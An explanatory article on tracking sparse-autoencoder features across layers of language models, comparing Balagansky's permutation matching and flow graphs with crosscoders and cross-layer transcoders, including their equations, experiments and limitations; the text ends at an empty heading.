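# Nikita Balagansky's cross-layer feature tracking compared with crosscoders and transcoders

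## Sparse autoencoder features and the problem of following them across layers

Cross-layer feature tracking is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Researchers have tools that break the model's internal state into features, components that a person can often name, such as "Polish surnames" or "dark matter". Most of these tools handle one layer at a time. Tracking a feature means finding where it came from in earlier layers and what becomes of it in later ones.

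Nikita Balagansky, a researcher at T-Tech and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, has co-written two papers on following features across layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) pairs up the features of two layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) chains features together through the whole model. Both methods compare the weights of trained feature dictionaries without running text through the model. At about the same time, the AI company Anthropic instead trained new dictionaries that span many layers from the start.

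### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, the Google model that Balagansky's papers mostly study, the list has 2,304 entries. Each layer updates the vector twice. An attention block adds something to it, and then an MLP, the layer's feed-forward block, adds something more:

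$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions by using the vectors of earlier tokens. The MLP works on each position separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every block reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by addition, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks below have added. Information therefore stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. Some MLP neurons seem to do this, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which would erase whatever they read. But information persists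 by default, which is the basic reason to expect the same feature at many layers.

The individual entries of the vector don't line up with concepts, for two reasons. First, the stream has no preferred axes. If the whole space is rotated and the weights are rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Second, models seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own axis and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, the network stored more than two of them, in overlapping directions. With this overlap, one active feature looks like a faint trace of several others. But rarely active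 features are seldom active at the same time, so the benefit of storing more of them can outweigh the interference.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a small separate network that takes the activation vector $x$ from one place in the model and rebuilds it as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

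The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row per feature. The SAE takes the dot product of $x$ with each row, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, which sets most of the results to zero. The output is $f$, the list of feature activations. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column per feature, called the feature's decoder direction. The SAE multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, then sums the results and a final bias to get $\hat{x}$, its reconstruction of $x$.

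Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released the public collection of SAEs on which most of Balagansky's experiments run. The SAEs he uses have 16,384 features for 2,304 dimensions, about seven per dimension. The widest in the collection have around a million. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is $\lambda$ times the number of non-zero entries of $f$. That number, averaged over many tokens, is the SAE's L0, the usual measure of its sparsity.

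Whoever trains an SAE partly chooses its L0. With a fixed dictionary size, fewer active features generally means a worse reconstruction, and there is no straightforward way to pick the best $\lambda$. Gemma Scope avoids the choice by offering several SAEs with different L0 values at each location. In the set that Balagansky and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, but in layers 0 to 4 it is 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. Neighbouring dictionaries can therefore differ by a factor of two in how many features they use per token, for reasons that may have little to do with the model. To address this dependence on a chosen L0, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) later trained a single SAE to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once, in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability and Accuracy*.

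The function $\sigma$ in Gemma Scope is JumpReLU:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z \cdot H(z - \theta)$$

Here $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, and every feature has its own learned threshold $\theta$. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* why a threshold helps. Suppose the encoder scores a feature at about 2 when it is present and about 0.3 when it is absent. The older ReLU function zeroes only negative scores, so it keeps the 0.3, which is a false positive. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false positive but also reduces the 2 to 1.5. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 0.3 and leaves the 2 unchanged. However, a step function gives no gradient for learning the threshold, and the paper's main technical contribution is a way to estimate this gradient from scores close to the threshold.

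Dividing a feature's encoder weights and bias by a positive constant and multiplying its decoder direction by the same constant leaves a plain ReLU SAE's output unchanged. With JumpReLU, the threshold must be divided by that constant too. The length of a decoder direction is therefore a convention, which matters when comparing two dictionaries. Gemma Scope fixes every decoder direction at length 1 during training, which leaves the information about scale in the activations and thresholds.

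Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary items "latents" and keep the word "feature" for the concepts that the model supposedly represents. Balagansky and the Anthropic teams use "feature" for the dictionary items, which is more common but makes it easy to forget that a match between two dictionary items is not automatically a match between two things in the model.

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders in place of MLPs in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because it is hard to describe how SAE features on either side of an MLP are connected across inputs. An experiment on one text might show that a "Polish surnames" feature before the MLP activates some feature after it, but not whether English surnames would do the same or whether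 Polish surnames always do. With transcoders, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the product of the earlier feature's activation on that text and a fixed number, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder row.

### Why feature 500 at layer 10 is not feature 500 at layer 11

Gemma Scope has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, "though many features likely overlap" (Lieberum et al.). The project took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers all of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with both SAEs and transcoders.

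In a suite like the original Gemma Scope, each SAE is trained on the activations at its own location, so the layer 11 dictionary is learned independently of the layer 10 dictionary. The numbering of features within each SAE is also arbitrary. Shuffling a trained SAE's features changes neither the reconstruction nor the loss, as long as each feature's encoder row, bias, threshold and decoder column move together. An SAE with 16,384 features therefore has 16,384 factorial equally good numberings, and the random starting weights determine which one training produces. The shared number is therefore no evidence that feature 500 at layer 10 corresponds to feature 500 at layer 11.

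Information persists in the residual stream, so a concept that the model computes once will reappear at later layers, with an unrelated number in each layer's SAE. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical model. Features 1 and 2 are present in the stream by some layer L. The MLPs in layers L+2 and L+3 combine them, say by a logical "and", into feature 3. All three are still present at layer L+4. Separate SAEs would find features 1 and 2 five times each and feature 3 three times, so three concepts become 13 dictionary items. Most arrows in a causal diagram of these features would show only that a feature at one layer causes itself at the next, which makes it harder to see the few arrows that describe the actual computation.

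The example is illustrative rather than measured, but real SAE suites are large enough for the same effect to occur. One residual-stream SAE with 16,384 features for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B gives about 426,000 features in total, and a concept that persisted through every layer would take up 26 of them.

A method for tracking features across layers must merge duplicates and also identify features that have no predecessor. Laptev and colleagues note that features in early layers tend to be low-level, such as those for words that start with certain letters, while features in later layers are more abstract and do more to guide the model's behaviour. Attention and MLP blocks must therefore create new features or rework old ones between layers. A method that links every feature to its nearest neighbour in the layer below would miss these changes.

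The drawing also presupposes a way to tell which five of the 13 items are feature 1. Identifying them is most of the difficulty in practice. Two items might count as the same feature because their decoder directions are close or because they are active on the same tokens, and these two tests can give different results.

### Three responses

One response is to leave the trained dictionaries unchanged and match their features by weights. SAE Match, released in October 2024 by Nikita Balagansky, Ian Maksimov and Daniil Gavrilov, looks for the reordering of one layer's features that best fits the next layer's. dblp lists the paper under ICLR 2025. The flow-graph paper, with Daniil Laptev as first author and Balagansky as second, followed on 5 February 2025 and was published at ICML 2025. It adds the attention and MLP outputs to the comparison to show which block a feature may have come from.

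Another response is to train one dictionary over many layers at once, so that features are linked across layers from the start. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method, the crosscoder, on 25 October 2024, the same month as SAE Match. A crosscoder feature has a single activation for all layers and a separate decoder direction for each. Lindsey and colleagues asked readers to treat their note like a lab-meeting presentation, so its numbers should be read with some caution. They thought that grouping SAE features after training, by the similarity of their activations, was possible in theory but probably difficult in practice, because SAE training is partly random. They credit Yun and colleagues, who in 2021 fitted one dictionary to the residual stream at all layers, as the first to track features across layers without deciding in advance which features to look for.

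The remaining response is to ask which features affect which, rather than which features are the same. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 27 March 2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a trained sparse model and traces effects through the replacement. The sparse model is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Lindsey's note had already described this design as a variant of the crosscoder, which also came from Anthropic. One feature that writes to many layers can replace a set of duplicates across those layers, but the transcoder must first be trained, and Ameisen and colleagues warn of "significant up-front cost and effort". By contrast, anyone who has downloaded Gemma Scope can try matching its residual-stream features from the weights alone.

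## Balagansky's methods: permutations and flow graphs

SAE Match assumes that most features stay the same as the residual stream passes through a layer, and that a feature that stays the same has the same decoder direction in both layers' dictionaries. Balagansky and colleagues state both assumptions in their conference slides. If both hold, two neighbouring dictionaries differ mainly in how their features are numbered, and the task is to find the permutation that matches them.

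### Matching by permutation

Call the decoder directions of one layer $a_1, \dots, a_F$ and those of a later layer $b_1, \dots, b_F$. A permutation $\pi$ gives every feature $i$ of the earlier layer a partner $\pi(i)$ in the later one, and no two features share a partner. SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared error:

$$\sum_i \|a_i - b_{\pi(i)}\|^2 = \sum_i \|a_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|b_j\|^2 - 2\sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}$$

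The two sums of squared lengths are the same for every permutation, because each feature appears exactly once. Minimising the error therefore means maximising the total dot product between paired features. This is a linear assignment problem, and standard solvers can find the best permutation without trying them all. Balagansky and colleagues also include the encoder weights in the error. In their early experiments, using the decoder weights alone worked about as well, but using the encoder weights alone worked much worse.

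Gemma Scope's decoder directions all have length 1, so information about scale has to come from the thresholds. The average threshold grows from layer to layer, roughly as the length of the residual stream vector does. Folding moves this information into the weights by dividing each feature's encoder row and bias by its threshold $\theta$, multiplying its decoder direction by $\theta$, and setting the new threshold to 1.

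For example, a feature with $\theta = 2$ and decoder direction $d$ might have a pre-activation (the encoder's score before the threshold) of 3. Before folding, 3 is above the threshold of 2, so the feature adds $3d$ to the reconstruction. Folding halves the pre-activation to 1.5 and the threshold to 1, and doubles the decoder direction to $2d$, so the feature still adds $1.5 \times 2d = 3d$. With a pre-activation of 1.8, the feature adds nothing in either case, since 1.8 is below 2 and the folded value, 0.9, is below 1.

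So the matching can change even though the SAE's output doesn't. For decoder weights, the solver now maximises the sum of $\theta_i\,\theta_{\pi(i)} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})$, which gives more weight to features with high thresholds and favours pairing them with each other.

The evidence that folding helps is mixed. Folded matching had a lower squared error than unfolded matching, but this was nearly guaranteed because the comparison used the error on folded weights, which folded matching minimises. Folding also raised the share of pairs with similar descriptions and the chance that paired features were active together, which is more informative. Laptev and colleagues later tested matching as a kind of transcoder and found that folding had almost no effect on finding the permutation and mainly helped to get the scale of the activations right.

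Permutations can be composed to follow a feature over several layers. If feature 12 at layer 10 matches feature 900 at layer 11, and feature 900 matches feature 31 at layer 12, then feature 12 maps to feature 31. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so 25 matchings between neighbouring layers are enough to give every feature a path through the whole model. But one wrong match puts the rest of the path on the wrong features, and Balagansky and his coauthors expected composition to get worse as the distance between layers grows.

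### The tests on Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches mainly by comparing short text descriptions of each feature, written by GPT-4o and published on the website Neuronpedia. They gave GPT-4o mini the descriptions of two matched features and asked whether the meanings were the same, possibly similar or different. Each experiment used about 1,600 of these judgements, covering 100 feature paths across 16 layers.

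The standard for rating two features as the "same" was fairly loose. The judge's instructions include an example answer that gives the top score to the pair "words related to data labeling and classification" and "various types of labels or identifiers used in a structured format". Features with similar descriptions can also respond to different text.

Between layers 19 and 20, the permutation matches two features about sports players and their statistics, but it also matches a feature for linguistic structures with one for historical events and timelines. A permutation must give every feature a partner, even if no good one exists, so bad pairs are unavoidable. The squared error helps to spot them, since pairs with a low error more often had similar meanings. But errors are typically larger at layers 23 to 24 than at layers 11 to 12, because the folded weights are larger, so one cutoff won't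 work for the whole model.

To measure how long features last, Balagansky and his coauthors started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and scored matched feature pairs from 1 (different) to 3 (same). The average score fell gradually but stayed meaningful for about five layers. Matching two distant layers directly worked well. Composed permutations gave adequate results for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but diverged from the direct matches as the layers grew farther apart.

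Before layer 10, the judge labeled almost no pairs "same". Balagansky et al. attribute this mainly to the uneven L0 of the early dictionaries. When they switched to SAEs with more even L0 values, explained variance (the share of variation in the true activations that the matched features reproduce) improved significantly.

Uneven L0 can't be the whole explanation, though. Before layer 10, L0 varies a lot only in layers 0 to 4. From layer 5 to layer 9 it stays between 68 and 73, about as even as anywhere in the model, yet "same" pairs are still nearly absent there. The improvement was also in explained variance, not in the judge's labels. The paper mentions the possibility that early features respond to several unrelated things and so are hard to describe. That fits layers 5 to 9 better, and it fits the finding that matched features in early layers are still active together some of the time.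 In that case, poor descriptions would account for part of the failure, and some of the early matches might be fine.

L0 also matters in the later layers. With five SAEs of different sparsity at layers 20 and 21, explained variance peaked at an L0 of about 70. With fewer active features, the SAE reconstructs poorly. Balagansky and his coauthors think that with more than 100, too many weak features have to be matched, and the mismatched ones push the reconstruction in the wrong direction. Methods without matching showed no such peak, which supports this explanation.

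### How much of the layer-skipping result is due to matching?

The result that looks most impressive at first is that matching can stand in for a layer of the model. Balagansky and colleagues encode the residual stream at layer $t$ with that layer's SAE, reorder the feature activations with the permutation, and decode them with the next layer's SAE:

$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}\, P\, f^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t+1)}$$

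The model then continues from $\hat{x}^{(t+1)}$, skipping the layer in between. On 100 samples each of web text, Wikipedia text and code, the loss rose only slightly for layers after the 10th, except at the last layer on code, where quality dropped.

But skipping a single late layer may do little harm regardless of what replaces it, because the residual stream carries nearly everything forward. The paper includes a suitable baseline for this, which reconstructs layer $t$ with its own SAE and uses the result as layer $t+1$, without any matching. Folded matching does worse than this baseline in the lower layers and performs as well only in later ones. In the sparsity experiment on layers 20 and 21, folded matching gave a higher loss than the baseline.

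The matching, therefore, is not what keeps the loss small. If the permutation captured something about what the skipped layer does to features, matching should beat reusing the old reconstruction, and it doesn't. Still, the matched decoder directions must be similar, at least for the features that contribute most, because replacing each direction with its partner does little damage, while a random permutation would presumably ruin the reconstruction.

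A further test supports this reading. Balagansky and his coauthors replaced only the pairs whose error fell below a cutoff and kept the old directions for the rest. Explained variance was generally higher when they replaced only the closest pairs. This is decent evidence that many late features persist, but it shows very little about the ones that change.

### From permutations to flow graphs

Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one partner. A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the earlier layer has the directions $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and the later layer has $b_1 = (0.96, 0.28)$ and $b_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. All four have length 1, so the dot products are cosine similarities:

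| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| $b_2$ | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A permutation can pair $b_1$ with $a_1$ and $b_2$ with $a_2$, for a total similarity of 1.56, or $b_1$ with $a_2$ and $b_2$ with $a_1$, for 1.08. Matching by permutation uses the higher total, so it traces $b_2$ to $a_2$ even though $b_2$ is closer to $a_1$. The method of Laptev and colleagues instead matches each later feature independently to its most similar predecessor. This top-1 matching traces both $b_1$ and $b_2$ to $a_1$ and leaves $a_2$ with no descendant. Neither result is quite right, because $b_2$ is a mixture of $a_1$ and $a_2$. Keeping the top two candidates would reveal the mixture. The paper defines such a version, but most of its experiments use only the best match.

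Flow graphs apply top-1 matching to three places at once. For a feature in the residual stream after a layer, the method finds the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction in the previous residual stream, $s^{(R)}$, in the MLP output, $s^{(M)}$, and in the attention output, $s^{(A)}$. The combination suggests where the feature came from:

| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ | Suggested origin |
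|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Translated: the feature was already there and passed through |
| High | High | Processed: the MLP or attention changed an existing feature |
| Low | High | Newborn: the MLP or attention created it |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by this measure |

What counts as "high" varies by layer. Repeating the step backwards from the matched residual feature and forwards to later layers produces the flow graph. The comparison requires all the directions to be in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs work on 2,048-entry vectors taken before attention writes to the 2,304-entry residual stream, so the authors had to train their own.

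### Testing the predecessors

Features with similar directions might still never be active together. To check this, Laptev and colleagues took 250 samples from each of four datasets (web pages, simple children's stories, mathematical text and Python code) and five random tokens from each sample. For every active residual feature at every layer, they recorded which of its three matched predecessors were active on the same token. There are seven possible combinations of active predecessors, plus an eighth group, "From nowhere", for features with no active predecessor.

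The similarity scores differed between the groups. One comparison was between features whose only active predecessor was in the MLP and features with active predecessors in both the MLP and attention. The attention scores differed significantly in every test. But the residual scores also differed in 67% of tests, although the residual predecessor was inactive in both groups, so a difference in a predecessor's score is weak evidence that its activity differs.

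"From nowhere" was the largest group. The authors suggest that some features activate sporadically or that the matching is wrong. Poor attention dictionaries may be another reason. Groups with attention were rare in Gemma and common in Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, and the authors suspect that their own attention SAEs weren't trained well enough. If a feature's attention predecessor were missing from the dictionary, the feature would seem to come from nowhere. The same feature can also fall into different groups on different tokens, so a single flow graph can't show its one true origin.

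Feature origins were uncertain up to about layer 5 and fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. The share of features with only a residual predecessor rose from layer 16 on, and the share with only an MLP predecessor fell after layer 18. This suggests that late layers create fewer new features, which is consistent with SAE Match working better there.

The deactivation experiment tests whether predecessor features cause their target features to activate. At layers 6, 12 and 18, Balagansky and his coauthors sampled about 13,000 active features from 35 web texts. For each target, they subtracted the predecessor's decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the model's state at that token, ran the rest of the layer, and checked whether the target was still active. Removing the most similar feature switched off the target far more often than removing one chosen at random from the five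 most similar, so the ranking by cosine similarity carries causal information.

For residual predecessors, part of this success comes from geometry. The residual stream carries a direction forward unless something changes it, so removing that direction usually weakens the response of a later feature with a similar direction. The result confirms that the information passed through the residual stream, but it doesn't show how the layer uses it.

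When several predecessors were active, removing one had less effect, and in most cases the target switched off only after all of them were removed. Even with no active matched predecessor left, the target was often about as likely to stay active as to switch off. Balagansky and his coauthors take this as a sign of causes that their method misses, such as attention to other tokens, other features or earlier layers. The graph can therefore identify a real contributor to a feature but miss others that are enough to keep it active.

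### Steering with many features

Steering means adding or removing feature directions while a model writes, to change what it writes about. Laptev and colleagues tried to suppress "scientific concepts and entities", starting from ten features on subjects such as gravity, dark matter and quantum theory. They built flow graphs from these features and kept the related ones that seemed relevant. The model then continued a prompt that makes physics hard to avoid: "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is". GPT-4o mini scored each text for coherence and for the presence of the theme.

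Intervening on the larger set of features across several layers worked better than steering only the ten starting features, and it depended less on choosing the right steering strength. Balagansky and his coauthors think this is because many small changes disturb the model's state less than one large change does.

They also tried to promote four themes (anger, mental health, weddings and religion) in text generated from the prompt "I think". Steering across layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. In a small extra experiment on research methodology, the best layer to steer was layer 5, which contained none of the starting features. They hadn't tuned the settings properly and say the conclusion might change.

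This evidence is promising but limited. The tests used six themes and two prompts, a language model did the scoring, and people chose some of the features by hand. The suppression experiment also compares a small set of features with a larger one, so the improvement might come from steering more physics features. An equally large set chosen by keyword from Neuronpedia, without a flow graph, would have been a useful control.

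### Particle physics and London

The paper's main example starts from feature 14548 in the layer 24 residual stream, which responds to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. Its ancestors are nearly all about particle physics back to layer 7. In earlier layers they are a looser mix of dark matter experiments, scientific notation and survey data. The residual ancestor at layer 0 has the description "elements that indicate neglect or care in familial relationships". Top-1 matching always returns a match, so without a cutoff the graph extends to layer 0 whether or not the feature has ancestors there.

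The layer 7 feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets and classification, but only 0.3 to its best match in the previous residual stream, a feature about dark matter detection. Laptev and colleagues interpret it as a processed feature, in which the MLP added a measurement theme to existing physics content.

The numbers seem to fit "newborn" better. The squared cosine, which is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, is about 67% for the MLP feature and 9% for the residual one. In the theme-promotion experiments, Balagansky and his colleagues cut their graphs wherever the residual similarity fell below 0.5. By that rule, this graph would break at layer 7 and again at layer 17, where the similarities are 0.79 for the MLP and 0.48 for the residual stream. At layer 17 the theme shifts towards gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces.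 Whether this is one feature that changes twice or three features in a row depends on a threshold that nobody has justified independently.

The London example started from a puzzling result by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, who found that steering strongly with a layer 12 feature for mentions of London made the model write about fashion shows and art exhibitions. When Laptev and colleagues built the flow graph for this feature, the features in earlier layers were clearly about fashion. They suggest that the London feature inherited meaning from these earlier features.

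They also leave other explanations open: the feature may stand for several things at once, its description may be wrong, the SAE may have made an error, or the model may spread the feature over several layers (cross-layer superposition). The authors also made the graph after seeing the surprising output, when they already knew to look for fashion. A much better test would be to predict odd steering results from flow graphs before steering the model.

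### The authors' open questions

Laptev summarised both papers on the forum LessWrong three days after the flow-graph paper came out. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* index dates the summary to 8 February 2025 and listed no comments on it as of April 2026.

The most ambitious proposal is to study whole flow graphs instead of individual features. Each graph would represent a concept, including where it appears, how it changes and where it disappears. The proposal leaves open how different graphs interact, and the London case raises the more basic question of whether a graph always follows a single concept.

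Nobody yet knows which features in a graph matter most when steering with many at once, how strongly to push each one, or what happens when you activate the target features and suppress their opposites together. Laptev and colleagues also point out that changing an early feature alters everything computed after it, so the features in a graph aren't independent controls. They suggest disentangling these connections as a next step.

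## Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders: learning the links by training

A match between two trained dictionaries can only be as good as the features they contain. Crosscoders need no matching because they learn the features and the links between them together during training.

### One activation, many directions

For each token, the crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues takes the activation vector $a^l$ from every layer $l$ and computes a single list of feature activations $f$. It then rebuilds every layer from that list:

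$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W_{\text{enc}}^l\, a^l + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W_{\text{dec}}^l\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^l$$

The encoder adds up the contributions of all layers before it applies the ReLU, which is why a feature has only one activation per token. A "Polish surnames" feature can still point one way at layer 5 and another way at layer 12, and its direction can have length zero at layer 1 if the model hasn't computed it yet. Training minimises

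$$\sum_l \|a^l - \hat{a}^l\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_l \|W_{\text{dec},i}^l\|$$

The penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the summed lengths of its decoder directions. A feature with activation 1 and a direction of length 1 at each of four layers gets a penalty of 4, the same total as four single-layer features. This makes the loss comparable with that of per-layer SAEs. Treating the four directions as one long vector would give a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, so merging the four features into one would halve the penalty.

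Because the summed penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for separate ones, training can split a shared feature into several. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which used a crosscoder to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Some features that seemed to exist only in the chat model were also present in the base model, but the crosscoder represented them there with other features. Keeping only the most active features in each batch, with no penalty on decoder length, largely fixed the problem.

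Besides removing duplicates, crosscoders are meant to handle what Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Each MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring MLPs work almost like two halves of one wider MLP, except that the later one also receives the earlier one's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can spread a single step over both MLPs. A dictionary trained on either MLP's output alone would then find only part of the resulting feature.

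The crosscoder described so far is acausal, meaning that a feature's activation can depend on layers above the one it helps to rebuild. That is fine for describing activations but awkward for explaining how the model computed them. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried causal versions:

| Variant | Each feature reads from | Each feature helps to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers |
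| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal (cross-layer transcoder) | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

### The 18-layer experiment

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, so the layers must share a lot of structure that separate SAEs learn repeatedly.

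When compared by training compute, however, the SAEs do better. Training a crosscoder with $F$ features takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ features each, so the SAEs get 18 times as many features for the same compute. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the compute to reach the same loss. An SAE is probably the better choice for describing only layer 12. But the crosscoder describes the whole model with far fewer active features, if each feature is counted once regardless of how many layers it spans.

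A compromise that takes less compute would be to restrict each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried this and found that no window size stood out, since the loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18. Features in this model apparently don't span a typical number of layers. Most peak at one layer and fade on either side, some abruptly, but many have decoder vectors that keep a substantial length through most of the network.

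### Features that turn as they go

SAE Match assumes that a persistent feature keeps its decoder direction. In the 18-layer crosscoder, most features' decoder directions were far more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. One example feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

The MLPs may be part of the reason. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Many features appeared in both places, but each feature's two directions were only weakly correlated on average. The MLP seems to pass on many features in a different direction, which would gradually rotate their directions in the residual stream.

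Slow drift does little harm to matching features between adjacent layers. If a feature's direction turns 18 degrees per layer, its cosine similarity from one layer to the next is still 0.95, which makes it easy to match. But if the turns all go the same way, after five layers the feature is at right angles to its original direction. The drift in the crosscoder could also be partly an artefact, since a single activation may cover two different things that happen to occur on the same tokens.

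In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one ordinary SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer, mostly in Pythia models, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. A feature therefore has the same direction at every layer but can have a different activation at each, the reverse of a crosscoder feature. They had first tried joining the layers' vectors into one long vector, as a crosscoder in effect does, but gave this up because a single set of activations can't show at which layer a feature switches on or off.

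They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. Individual features were active at many layers over many tokens, but on a single token a feature was usually active at only one layer, which varied from token to token. The variance of a feature's activity over layers was about 1 to 10% as large for a single token as for all tokens together.

Drift would explain this well, because a concept whose direction changes would stop matching one fixed direction and start matching another. But the SAE also kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature that merely weakened would also disappear. Lawson and colleagues tried translating every layer into the last layer's coordinates first, and the results changed little, so a rotation shared by all features is probably not the main cause.

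### Replacing the MLPs

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives up describing the residual stream and predicts what the MLPs add to it. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $y^\ell$ is the MLP's output there, and

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

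The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that features at layer $\ell'$ write to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. The training loss adds the squared errors over all layers to a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's decoder directions. Lindsey and colleagues had avoided this option in their crosscoder experiments. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a feature can add at most $\lambda$ to the penalty on a token, however many layers it writes to.

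Ameisen and colleagues then replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model with the CLT's predictions, while attention ran as usual. To leave out trivial predictions, they tested this replacement model on prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. That match rate is good for a model with no MLPs, but too low for the replacement model to be much use as an explanation of the original.

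For any one prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. It keeps attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values in the original model, and adds an error term at each layer and token to make up the difference between the CLT's prediction and the true MLP output. These error terms force the local model's output to match the original's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

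### How an attribution graph works

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another's pre-activation linear. An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^\top J_\ell\; e_t$$

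where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is its decoder direction for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder row. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries the effect from the source's token and layer to the target's, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose a feature with activation 2 writes to the MLP outputs at layers 3 and 4, and a target feature on the same token reads at layer 5. If the two decoder directions have dot products of 0.3 and 0.1 with the target's encoder row, the edge weight is $2 \times (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8$, ignoring attention and normalisation. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, though part of that sum may come from unexplained error terms.

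The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### Shorter paths

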